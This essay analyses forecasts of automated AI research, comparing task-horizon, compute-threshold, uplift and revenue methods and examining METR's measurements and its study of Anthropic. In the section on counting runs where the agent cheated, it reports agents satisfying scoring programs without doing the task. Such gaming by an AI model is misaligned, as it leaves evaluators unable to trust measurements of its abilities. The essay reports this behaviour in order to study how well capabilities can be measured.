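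In August 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that it had begun to estimate the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder in three ways, and that all three gave similar dates in its model. One used METR's time horizons, another used the revenue of the leading AI company, and the third used coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo wrote that the three had agreed "independently", since he had guessed the inputs without working out the results, and he became slightly more confident in his forecast.

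The three methods use different data to set the threshold, but the same simulation of compute and research then produces the date. If the simulation has compute growing too fast, all three dates will be too early. The team also acknowledged that it might have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed its existing views. Lifland had seen the results of a simplified uplift model before he set his own uplift inputs.

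Kokotajlo's date from that simplified model partly reflects other people's judgement. He put present uplift at 2 and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. The model assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. That quantity has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings. With his chosen doubling time of five months, the model gives May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff had suggested about 3.5 months, which would give November 2027. He chose the longer time partly in deference to Lifland and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who both thought uplift was growing more slowly.

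Forecasters made many of these corrections after short timelines had become common. Alexander says that the re-run's date of 2030 "matches the current vibes", and a forecaster is less likely to look for errors in a result that everyone around them finds plausible. However, the AI Futures Project's corrections to its own model in December 2025 moved its date several years later, and Crox's first correction replaced a weak estimate with better measurements, so it would have been right whatever date it produced.

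Around 2000, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg each predicted AGI in the late 2020s by comparing computing power with the brain. They did so before there was data on AI agents and before current expectations about AI took hold. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* credits this approach with a surprisingly good track record, but the record is good only if AGI arrives around then, which is the question at issue. The roboticist Hans Moravec used a similar method in 1988 to predict 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040.

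Extrapolating AI revenue, which relies on neither brain comparisons nor agent tests, also gives an early date. AI companies' combined revenue was about $20 billion a year in late 2025 and growing about fourfold annually. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 trillion, about the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. However, fast-growing industries have always levelled off before reaching that size, and nobody knows what level of revenue would correspond to AGI.

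The agreement in November 2026 looks stronger than any before it, and its evidence is the most concentrated. Lifland and colleagues used several methods to date the Superhuman AI Researcher, and almost all of them pointed to 2027:

- Extending the recent rise in AI's research taste in a straight line gives July or September 2027.
- Extending the growth in how much faster staff say AI makes their work gives mid-2028.
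- Extending Anthropic's figures for the share of its research tasks that AI has automated gives late 2027.
- Extending the rise in research speedup per point on Epoch's benchmark index gives July or December 2027.
- A simple model of Davidson's gives some time in 2027, if AI can keep speeding up software research without more compute.
- The AI Futures Model gives February 2027 in the runs that match the speedup METR estimated at Anthropic.

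Most of these dates depend on what Anthropic's staff and models did in 2026. If Anthropic's employees overestimate how much AI helps them, or if METR's researchers misjudged the company's internal evidence, several of the dates would move later together. Mother Jones reports that Cotra thought the debate most urgently needed much more and better concrete evidence. She also said that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, so Cotra, the best-known compute-threshold forecaster, is now reacting to the same findings as the task-horizon forecasters.

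People looking at those findings still disagree about the date. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". He thinks the forecasters were right to move their dates earlier, but he worries that some are overreacting. Many of the changes look to him like late corrections by people who should already have believed what Anthropic and OpenAI said about their internal progress.

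## Which method changes more when AI agents improve?

When a company releases a surprisingly good AI agent, a task-horizon forecast moves earlier, sometimes by years. A forecast from biological anchors moves slightly later. The forecasts respond differently because the new agent changes a different input in each model.

### Where a new result enters each model

The biological anchors method doesn't measure what agents can do. A forecaster can only check whether a trained model is transformative, and so far none has been. Each time a larger model falls short, the forecaster can rule out the lowest compute thresholds, as Cotra did in 2020 for everything below 10^23 FLOP.

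Suppose a forecaster's uncertainty about the threshold's exponent is a normal distribution with a mean of 35 and a standard deviation of 4, so the median threshold is 10^35 effective FLOP. If a model trained with 10^28 effective FLOP is not transformative, the forecaster removes the 4% of the distribution below 28, which moves the median exponent to 35.2. At twelvefold annual growth in effective compute, the extra 0.2 orders of magnitude delay the date by about two months. If a model trained with 10^32 also fell short, the forecaster would remove 23% of the original distribution, and the date would be about thirteen months later than the original estimate.

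The failed model's abilities do not affect this calculation. A system that can do a day's programming counts the same as one that can only finish sentences, as long as neither is transformative. A forecaster who takes a failed model's strong abilities as a sign that the threshold is near has to change the anchors' weights by hand.

Davidson's model can use this information because it includes the share of tasks that AI can already do. Crox put that share at 2.5% for the AI research tasks of late 2024. In that range, the share rises about 4.5-fold for each OOM. If a better test showed that the same systems could do 10%, the model would put full automation about 0.9 OOMs closer, or ten months at twelvefold annual growth. The forecaster still has to judge the share, since no benchmark measures what percentage of research an agent can do.

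In a task-horizon model, a new agent's measured horizon can change the estimates of both the current horizon and its growth rate. If the agent's horizon falls on the fitted line, neither estimate changes and the forecast date stays the same. If its horizon is twice what the line predicted, one of the remaining doublings has already happened, which moves the date seven months closer at a seven-month doubling time. A change in the growth rate usually matters more. With seven doublings left, cutting the doubling time from seven months to four moves the date 21 months closer, from 49 months away to 28.

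A growth rate fitted to a handful of models can also change because of noise. METR's first suggestion that horizons had begun to double every three to five months relied on six data points, according to *METR Time Horizons*. Data from later models gave a doubling time of about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year, so the early estimate was right. But a forecaster who had adopted it immediately would have moved the predicted date by years on little evidence.

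### The revision of early 2026

AI Futures Project listed four main reasons for moving its Automated Coder dates about a year and a half earlier in the first quarter of 2026:

- The forecasters switched to METR's enlarged task suite.
- They added results for three new models, Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.
- They cut their estimate of the present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland).
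- Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon that he thought an Automated Coder needs from three years to one.

Only the results from the new models were new evidence about AI agents. The enlarged task suite gave a faster trend mostly because it measured the same models again on different tasks. The doubling-time estimate combined both kinds of data with a closer analysis of the existing points, and the change to the horizon requirement was a judgement.

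By a rough calculation, about three quarters of the change in Kokotajlo's date came from the growth rate and a quarter from the requirement. Going from an 80% horizon of one hour to three work-years (6,000 hours) takes 12.6 doublings. With steady growth, these take 69 months at the old doubling time and 50 at the new one. Cutting the requirement to one work-year removes 1.6 doublings, or another six months. His actual median moved by less than the 25 months this implies, probably because his model usually has growth speeding up, which shortens the later doublings.

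Kokotajlo lowered the requirement because Opus 4.6 had impressed him, so the same agent moved his date twice. That is reasonable if Opus 4.6 did better work than its horizon suggested, because a given horizon would then indicate more ability than he had thought. If its measured horizon already reflected what impressed him, he counted the evidence twice.

The group also considered evidence from outside METR's tests. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had passed $2.5 billion in annualised revenue nine months after its release. By the group's count, real events were moving about 65% as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario, which would put the Automated Coder in 2028. Some company researchers whom the group respected still expected automated AI research sooner than the group did. The group gave this a little weight, because if nobody at the companies had expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that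 would have been a good reason to doubt that one would arrive by then.

### Uplift and revenue as further evidence

When the group added coding uplift and revenue to its ways of setting the threshold in August 2026, it gave uplift the most weight.

The uplift method extrapolates uplift minus 1, which is the extra coding output that AI provides. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, average uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The extra output therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which is about 3.6 doublings, or one every two months. Kokotajlo used a longer doubling time, partly because Claude Mythos, the model behind the later figure, was well above Anthropic's usual trend.

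Staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them, but this would not affect the growth rate if they exaggerated by the same factor in both surveys. If they reported three times the true gain each time, the true gains would be about 0.08 and 1, still a twelvefold rise. The estimated doubling time would be too short only if the exaggeration had grown.

Outsiders have doubted whether such surveys measure much. METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's February risk report found that a staff survey cited there provided little evidence, because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting people to give well-calibrated answers. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asks what the later survey's question was and how long people spent answering it.

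Thomas Kwa of METR tried instead to estimate uplift from the amount of code merged. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026) assumed that the code was as good and as concise as before, and every economic model he tried then implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. He presented this as his own opinion, and others at METR disagreed. If AI writes longer code for the same job, the true figure is lower.

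With the uplift method, the requirement is easier to guess but the present level is harder to measure. An Automated Coder's uplift is 20 in the group's simple model and 32 in its full model, a difference of only 0.7 doublings, or three and a half months at Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time. By comparison, time-horizon requirements of one year and 125 years are seven doublings apart. But estimates of today's uplift range from 1.2 or less in a METR study, which METR thought was biased downwards, to 4 in Anthropic's survey. An uplift of 1.2 leaves 6.6 doublings to go and an uplift of 4 leaves 2.7, a difference of about twenty months.

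The revenue method uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one score. The leading AI company's annualised revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and in August the index was rising by about 15 points a year. The forecasters extend this relationship to the revenue they guess a company would have when it first gets an Automated Coder. They expect revenue growth to slow soon, so they assume it will grow five- to sevenfold a year instead of tenfold.

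A better agent can raise both the index and sales, but revenue also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers. Growth in combined revenue depends on each company's share of the total as well. According to Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the combined revenue of frontier companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. At those rates, combined revenue grows about fourfold a year if Anthropic earns a tenth of the total and almost sevenfold if it earns half. Combined growth can therefore speed up as Anthropic's share rises, even if neither company grows faster than before.

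### Lasting change or one-time gain?

Most explanations of the faster horizon growth since 2024 attribute much of it to reinforcement learning (RL), training that rewards a model for completing tasks. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL takes up a sizeable share of spending on compute. For example, if a company raised RL from 1% to 50% of its training compute in two years, its RL compute would grow fiftyfold even if its total compute stayed the same. After that, RL's share could at most double.

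If a burst of algorithmic progress speeds up task-horizon growth only temporarily, a forecaster who extends the recent trend will predict too early a date. With seven doublings left, steady four-month doublings take 28 months. If growth returns to seven-month doublings after the first three, the total is 40 months. A compute-threshold forecaster also has to decide whether the burst will last.

The evidence so far favours a lasting change, at least on Epoch's index. In a November 2026 post on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page begun in 2024, nostalgebraist (2024) argued that the index's slope roughly doubled around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 and that the index has risen at a steady rate since. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, depend heavily on RL. If their gain had been a single jump, the index should have returned to its old slope.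 Growth could still slow now that RL's share is high.

### METR's study of Anthropic

The speedup that METR studied at Anthropic is more recent. Its researchers worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and staffing, internal surveys and about fifteen interviews. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so the main measure in the public report is AECI, Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, which gave the 1.9-fold speedup since October 2025. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3.

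The researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup. They tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI help, but thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. If those figures are right, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI help.

The estimated speedup depends on the analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports 1.1 to 2.9 for different ways of analysing the benchmarks, and 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic had given 1.7 in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express lists three of these models, whose training runs finished between July and October. Part of the estimated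 speedup depends on their scores, but outsiders cannot test them.

METR's report was about a hundred pages long before redactions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and might help other companies go faster. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis. METR had read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and judged that the public one understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

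Because evidence is missing, it matters what the researchers believed beforehand. The blogger Zvi wrote on thezvi that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. This makes it less likely that their expectations biased their conclusion, but outsiders still have to trust their reading of evidence that METR itself says had several plausible interpretations.

METR said its estimate could be too high because the index favours tasks with checkable answers, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. The estimate could be too low because some growth rates had recently risen further, and because the index has sometimes risen more slowly than AI's real-world effects. The researchers saw no major bottleneck for the next twelve months, but their view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the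 study.

nostalgebraist offered a different explanation for the timing. On Epoch's public index, the 2024 speedup came almost entirely from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models show no break that year, but their slope roughly doubled in late 2025. So each company sped up about twofold, once, and Anthropic's speedup may be the same gain from RL arriving a year later. Nobody credited AI coding agents for OpenAI's speedup, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. This fits METR's view that other causes mattered in late 2025. METR thought that AI help had since become the main cause, but the public cannot see most of its reasons.

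Another alternative is a single jump at Mythos, Anthropic's largest family of models, followed by a steeper slope. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph this way, and it also fits the points well, with the later slope 1.63 times the earlier one. dprkay guessed that the pace was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and had only recently doubled it. Staff growth may also have contributed, since two of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor.

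A forecast changes considerably depending on which of these figures it uses. The table's illustrative assumptions are that the horizon used to double every four months, that seven doublings remain, and that the horizon's growth speeds up as much as the index did.

| Estimate of the speedup | Factor | Time for seven doublings |
|---|---|---|
| No speedup | 1.0 | 28 months |
| METR's lowest analysis | 1.1 | 25 months |
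| With other companies' models | 1.4 | 20 months |
| dprkay's jump and steeper slope | 1.63 | 17 months |
| Haiku 5.5 documentation | 1.7 | 16 months |
| METR's main benchmark estimate | 1.9 | 15 months |
| METR's highest analysis | 2.9 | 10 months |

### What the speedup implies for each method

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra works out how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the pace of progress. She did not take part in METR's study or see the unredacted report. She reasons that the whole acceleration must come from better algorithms, because growth in training compute has not sped up. At Epoch's rates (3.6-fold annual growth in compute and threefold in algorithms), effective compute grows by 1.03 orders of magnitude a year, of which algorithms contribute 0.48. To double the total, algorithms would have to contribute 1.51, about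 three times as much as before. Cotra's own estimate is two to three times.

If researchers' labour and compute for experiments are equally important to finding better algorithms, labour has to rise by the square of the speedup in algorithms, so a two- to threefold speedup requires four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the labour uplift needed today. Cotra suggests an uplift of about ten times, with much uncertainty, and notes that Anthropic's staff report about twelve. METR treated those reports, which came from informal Slack polls, as very weak evidence.

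Squaring also enlarges any error in the estimate. With Epoch's rates, a doubling of progress implies a tenfold labour uplift, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The 1.4-fold speedup that METR found when it included other companies' models implies an uplift of only about 3.5.

These numbers would change the uplift forecast a great deal. In August, Kokotajlo put coding uplift at 2, which left 4.25 doublings to his Automated Coder level of 20. An uplift of 3.5 would leave almost three doublings, or about fifteen months, and an uplift of 10 would leave just over one, or about five months. Cotra's figure covers all research labour and Kokotajlo's covers coding, where AI probably helps more, so using Cotra's figure may understate how close the threshold is.

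Davidson's formula for how much automation multiplies research output can be reversed to estimate, from the same uplift, how much research AI has automated. A twofold uplift implies that AI does between 21% and 50% of research tasks, and a tenfold uplift implies between 54% and 90%. Either would be far above Crox's 2.5% for late 2024. If the tenfold uplift is right, AI has already crossed much of the range over which Davidson's feedback loop operates, and the simulation would have little time left to run.

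A forecaster using biological anchors would change the growth rate but not the threshold. If effective compute now grows by 2.07 OOMs a year instead of 1.03, a gap of six OOMs closes in about three years instead of almost six. The forecast therefore changes a lot with evidence that research itself has sped up, though it hardly changes with what an individual agent can do. The shorter forecast assumes that a benchmark index tracks effective compute, and that one company's pace will last and spread to the rest of the industry.

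METR's tasks are too short to measure the newest models reliably, so task-horizon forecasters have to infer the horizon from the index. A straight line on the index corresponds to steady doubling of the horizon, so an index rising twice as fast would halve the doubling time. However, Naam presents evidence that OpenAI's horizon on real work grew much more slowly between June and October than such extrapolations predict, which is a reason to shorten the doubling time by less than half.

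The AI Futures Model also has to avoid counting AI's help twice. Until August 2026, its forecasters assumed that humans alone would have made progress at the present pace. They used that pace to estimate how much effective compute each doubling of the horizon takes, then ran the model forward with AI help included. But if AI is already speeding up research, some of the recent horizon growth came from that help, so the model would underestimate the effective compute behind each doubling, set the threshold too low and give too early a date. The group corrected this in August, when it judged that AI's contribution was no longer negligible. With a speedup as large as the one METR reports, the old assumption would have caused a much larger error.

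## How far can measured time horizons be trusted as evidence?

A fault in METR's method can make every measured horizon too long or too short, distort the growth rate, or only add noise. A wrong growth rate usually does the most harm to a forecast. Noise doesn't bias the forecast date, but it widens the range of dates consistent with the data.

### Few long tasks and fewer human timings

METR's January 2026 suite has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR had human timings for only five of them and estimated the length of the rest. It is also hard to estimate the limit of an agent that solves most of the suite, because it fails so few tasks. Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was estimated at 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes. On the older suite, the upper end of the interval was 1,268 minutes.

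The next models were closer to the top of the task suite. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval of 5 to 66 hours. The two ends are about 3.7 doublings apart, or about 15 months of progress at four months per doubling. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." For Claude Mythos Preview, METR's interval was 8.5 to 55 hours.

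In a January 2026 note on the limits of its method, METR gives two reasons why errors in individual time horizons matter less for the growth rate. The same tasks tend to be hard for different agents, so comparisons between models are more precise than their separate intervals suggest. The task lengths also span a factor of about 10,000, or about 13 doublings. If METR had made its longest tasks look twice as long as they are, it would have added one doubling to 13, an error of about 8%. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time is 131 days, with an interval of 107 to 161 days, so seven doublings would take between 25 and 37 months.

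That reply is weaker for the recent speedup. Tom Cunningham of METR has pointed out that most of the long tasks lack human timings, so a consistent error in their estimated lengths could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. Older models failed nearly all of these tasks, so the error would change only the newest horizons. If the measured horizon doubled three times in a year, but one of those doublings came from overestimated task lengths, the true doubling time was six months rather than four.

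In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and she wrote on Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts for software engineering already looked much too conservative, though she did not take the specific number literally. The lower end of METR's interval for Opus 4.6, 5.3 hours, is the same as its central estimate for Opus 4.5, so the measurement alone is a weak basis for a large revision.

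### The sixteen-hour ceiling

Because METR's January suite can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, forecasters infer longer ones from the Epoch Capabilities Index. Among the models METR tested, each doubling of the 80% horizon corresponded to a rise of about five points on the index, so a rise of 15 points a year implies a doubling every four months. This assumes the relationship holds at horizons nobody has measured.

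On 20 November 2026, METR released harder tests, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented results for public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

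A 40-hour horizon is only 1.3 doublings beyond the old ceiling, and the growth rate is close to the one forecasters were already using. The new result therefore reduces the doubt about whether the trend continued past 16 hours. If METR estimated the lengths of the added tasks without timing people, Cunningham's worry applies to them too.

### Are the human times wrong?

The most extensive criticism of METR's human timings is Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph*. Of the 170 tasks in the original suite, 97 came from a collection called HCAST, which supplies most of the data points between one minute and several hours. METR had 286 successful human attempts at these tasks, about three per task, by people it recruited mainly through its employees' professional networks. Witkin objects that nobody can generalise from so few people to software engineers as a whole, and that METR paid by the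 hour, which rewards slow work.

His own account of the pay weakens the second objection. METR paid $50 to $100 an hour, plus a bonus for success and another for finishing faster than anyone else who tried the task. The speed bonus was the hourly rate multiplied by the average completion time. If a task pays $100 an hour and takes people four hours on average, working an extra hour earns $100, but finishing fastest earns a $400 bonus.

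The small sample makes individual task lengths noisy, and the recruiting may make them all too long or too short. METR's note lists other choices that could shift all the estimates. METR left out failed attempts, and counting a failed six-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes more than six hours would lengthen the estimates. Using the arithmetic mean of the successful times would raise them by about 25%. Engineers at the leading AI companies would be faster than the people METR timed, so using their times would shorten the estimates.

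If any of these choices multiplies all the human times by the same factor, every horizon changes by that factor and the doubling time stays the same. If METR's participants took twice as long as the right comparison group would have, the horizons are twice as long as they should be and the forecast is four months early, provided the forecaster chose the horizon requirement without allowing for the error. Witkin thinks that severely compromised human times would compromise the whole benchmark. This is true for measuring what a particular agent can do today, but much less true for a forecast that depends mainly on growth.

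### Practice on the test

Witkin's point about training data is more serious for the growth rate. About a third of HCAST's tasks have public solutions. Models may have seen these in training, so their scores may overstate their ability. Witkin could check 35 of the 46 groups of related HCAST tasks in METR's original suite. Eleven contained tasks with public solutions, and in another ten the tasks themselves were public.

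Companies can also train for the kinds of task that METR uses. *How to game the METR plot* argues that only 14 tasks covered the range from about 1.5 to 3.5 hours, that most HCAST tasks of this length are cybersecurity contests or machine-learning engineering, and that OpenAI has openly targeted these skills. With 14 tasks, solving one more raises the success rate in that range by about seven percentage points. If companies trained more on such tasks with each generation of models, that training raised the newest horizons most, and the trend line is too steep.

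METR has found similar exponential trends in other domains, which targeted practice on its own software tasks cannot explain. The horizons themselves were about as long in mathematics as in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for work that requires an agent to read a computer screen. Practice is also less of a problem when it builds the skills being forecast. Training an agent on machine-learning engineering may inflate its score, but it is also training for AI research, so the gain misleads a forecaster only to the extent that it doesn't carry over to new tasks.

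METR acknowledges in its note that it is doubtful whether measured time horizons carry over to real work. Any task that a program can score can also be used to train agents, so scorable tasks that don't overstate agents' abilities have to be more realistic than the ones AI companies write, and such tasks are hard to create.

### Counting runs in which the agent cheated

Agents sometimes satisfy the scoring program without doing the task. METR uses language models and keyword searches to look for such runs, and then several people review the suspicious ones and decide how to score them. METR's June 2026 time-horizon estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the cheating.

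Counting every run in which the agent cheated as a failure must give the lowest estimate, and counting every one as a success must give the highest. Neither is clearly right, because an agent that cheated hasn't shown that it could do the task but might have done it honestly if it had tried. The two estimates are 4.6 doublings apart, or about 18 months at four months per doubling. This gap is wider than the whole interval for Opus 4.6. A forecaster can use either convention if METR applies it to every model and newer models don't cheat more often. If they do, the convention also changes the growth rate.

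### Half the time is not often enough

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about AI progress, made a different objection after METR measured Claude Mythos Preview. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he argues that the main weakness of current AI is unreliability, which a chart of 50% success doesn't address. He adds that METR's suite can still measure progress at 80% or 95% success, so Mythos had exhausted it only at the arbitrary 50% level.

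METR itself says that a 50% horizon doesn't mean people can hand over every shorter task, because some work is worth automating only if the success rate is above 98%. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the share of work that an agent can do. An agent that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways, and each failure then takes more human time.

An agent's time horizon can be much shorter at higher success rates. If METR's curve held above 80%, an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon a fifth as long would have a 98% horizon of about eight minutes. No one can check this figure with the present task suite. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 varied tasks at each length and almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of mistakes in their design, even a perfect agent would never reach 99%.

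METR expects the horizon at high reliability to grow as fast as the horizon at 50% success, because the 50% and 80% horizons have doubled at nearly the same pace. But METR's curve has only two parameters, so the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement. When an agent gets better at very long tasks, its estimated 80% horizon can even fall, because the curve flattens to fit the new successes. The similar growth rates are therefore weaker evidence than they appear, and this is a bigger problem for forecasts that set their required horizon at 80% success than for those that set it at 50%.

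### Work with checkable answers

METR's tasks are tidier than most real work because they have clear instructions and automatic scoring. Witkin notes that no model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, the half he considers closer to real work. The study dates from 2025 and is weak evidence of how well today's agents perform. In later work, METR found that scores fell substantially when it judged the whole piece of work instead of running automatic tests.

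Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found that horizons are far longer on software work that an agent can easily check, and so keep correcting, than on other software work. A single horizon for "software tasks" therefore averages two very different abilities, and changing the mix of tasks in the suite changes the measured horizon even if the agents stay the same.

The November update tested judgement directly. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and according to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results matter more for forecasts of the Superhuman AI Researcher than of the Automated Coder, because much of a coder's work has tests. A horizon trend on checkable tasks could correctly date the Automated Coder without showing much about how long the Superhuman AI Researcher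 would take to follow.

OpenAI's internal data show a less clear split between coding and judgement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents working without human help succeed 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Some of the lowest rates are for engineering, the skill that METR's suite was meant to measure.

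### Horizons inside OpenAI and Google

The most direct challenge to the horizon forecasts uses the same OpenAI data. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam compares benchmark horizons with how well agents did the work that staff at OpenAI and Google gave them. At 80% success, he finds a real-work horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The horizons he infers from the Epoch index are 33 times longer for OpenAI (roughly nine hours) and 41 times longer for Google (roughly six hours).

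METR timed newcomers, while staff at an AI company know their own code, and Naam mentions an estimate that an expert could be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's task lengths reflect its own staff's speed, this would explain most of the gap and leave a factor of about three unexplained. Real requests can also be ambiguous or impossible, and tools can break. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for this and says the adjustment hardly affects his conclusions. The benchmark figures in his comparison are inferred from the index, because METR had not measured these models on its old suite.

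He also says that the AI 2027 scenario overestimated real-work horizons more than a hundredfold. But the scenario's horizons were on METR's scale, so that figure includes both the difference between benchmarks and real work and the scenario's own error.

A 33-fold correction to the level of measured horizons is close to what some forecasters had already assumed. Lifland's 2025 horizon requirement included a factor of 20 for the difference between METR's tasks and real work. Replacing 20 with 33 adds 0.7 doublings, or about three months. A forecaster who had made no allowance for the difference would need to add five doublings, or 20 months.

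Naam's claim that the gap is growing would do far more damage, because it concerns the growth rate. OpenAI's estimates allow a rough check. Between March and October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Drawing METR's type of curve through each pair of figures gives these horizons:

| Success rate | March | October | Implied doubling time |
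|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The real-work horizon grew almost as fast as METR's recent trend at 50% success, but at 80% it hardly grew, which fits Naam's finding. Two points are a weak basis for a curve, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data. Still, the choice of doubling time changes the forecast by more than a decade. Going from 16 minutes to a working month at 80% success takes 9.3 doublings, or about three years if the horizon doubles every four months and nearly fifteen if it doubles every nineteen.

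The 80% horizon might have stalled for reasons that have little to do with task length. If 15% of requests fail whatever the agent does, because the instructions are unclear or a tool is broken, the agent has to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. The measured horizon would stay short while the agent improved a great deal, and it could lengthen quickly once staff fixed the tools. If the failures instead come from the agents' own poor judgement, the slow growth is real, and forecasts based on METR's trend put automation much too early.

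OpenAI cautions, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), that researchers may also have given agents a different mix of tasks as the models improved. If the tasks became harder but stayed the same length, the figures understate how fast the agents improved. A fixed benchmark avoids this problem by testing every model on the same tasks, but those may not be the tasks researchers need done.

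## Are compute-requirement forecasts mostly their authors' prior guesses?

Cotra's biological anchors method doesn't test agents, so it avoids METR's problems with task lengths and cheating agents. Its critics have a more basic objection, which is that nobody has observed the compute threshold for transformative AI. The medians of Cotra's six anchors run from 10^28 to 10^41 FLOP, or thirteen orders of magnitude (OOMs), and no experiment in 2020 could show which was right, so she weighted them by her own judgment. If those weights determine the date, the forecast is prior-dominated, and the trends in chip prices and spending only convert her guess into a year.

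In *Biological Anchors*, Alexander (2022) counts seventeen orders of magnitude instead of thirteen because he uses the computation of a human childhood without Cotra's adjustments. He writes that a pessimist might say such a range "barely constrains our expectations at all".

### Does the brain's computation tell us anything?

Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the most sweeping version of the complaint in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a dialogue between himself and invented versions of other forecasters, starting with Hans Moravec. In 1988 Moravec projected that the best computers would perform 10^13 operations a second by about 2010, which he took to be the brain's rate, and he expected strong AI around then. Computers reached that speed in 2008, but no one had built strong AI.

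Yudkowsky's invented Moravec argues that two tenfold errors in the same direction would shift his forecast by only about seven years. Cotra's method relies on the same defense, since its date depends on the logarithm of the threshold. Yudkowsky answers that the date depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how fast knowledge of algorithms grows, and how much computing power AGI takes at each level of knowledge. Graphs show only the first. He writes that "we know almost nothing" about the last, so he sees no reason to expect an error of only one or two orders of magnitude.

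Yudkowsky compares computation with electricity. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AGI as soon as computers can draw 20 watts, because we know that brains and chips use energy in very different ways. They may use computation just as differently, and we know too little about either to tell. Yudkowsky was confident that a well-designed mind would need less computation than a brain, partly because chips can do a billion steps one after another while a neuron fires a few hundred times a second at most. He didn't claim to know how much less, so he couldn't use this to predict a date.

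Holden Karnofsky replied that he would take a forecast based on power use seriously if the evidence for it resembled the evidence for computation. AI performance would have to improve steadily as useful power rose, and AI would have to be starting to see and understand speech just as its power use came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's. Computation met both conditions. This is a good answer to the claim that the brain's computation is irrelevant, but it doesn't show which of the six thresholds is right. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepts most of the critics' specific objections and defends the method mainly as a soft upper bound on the date.

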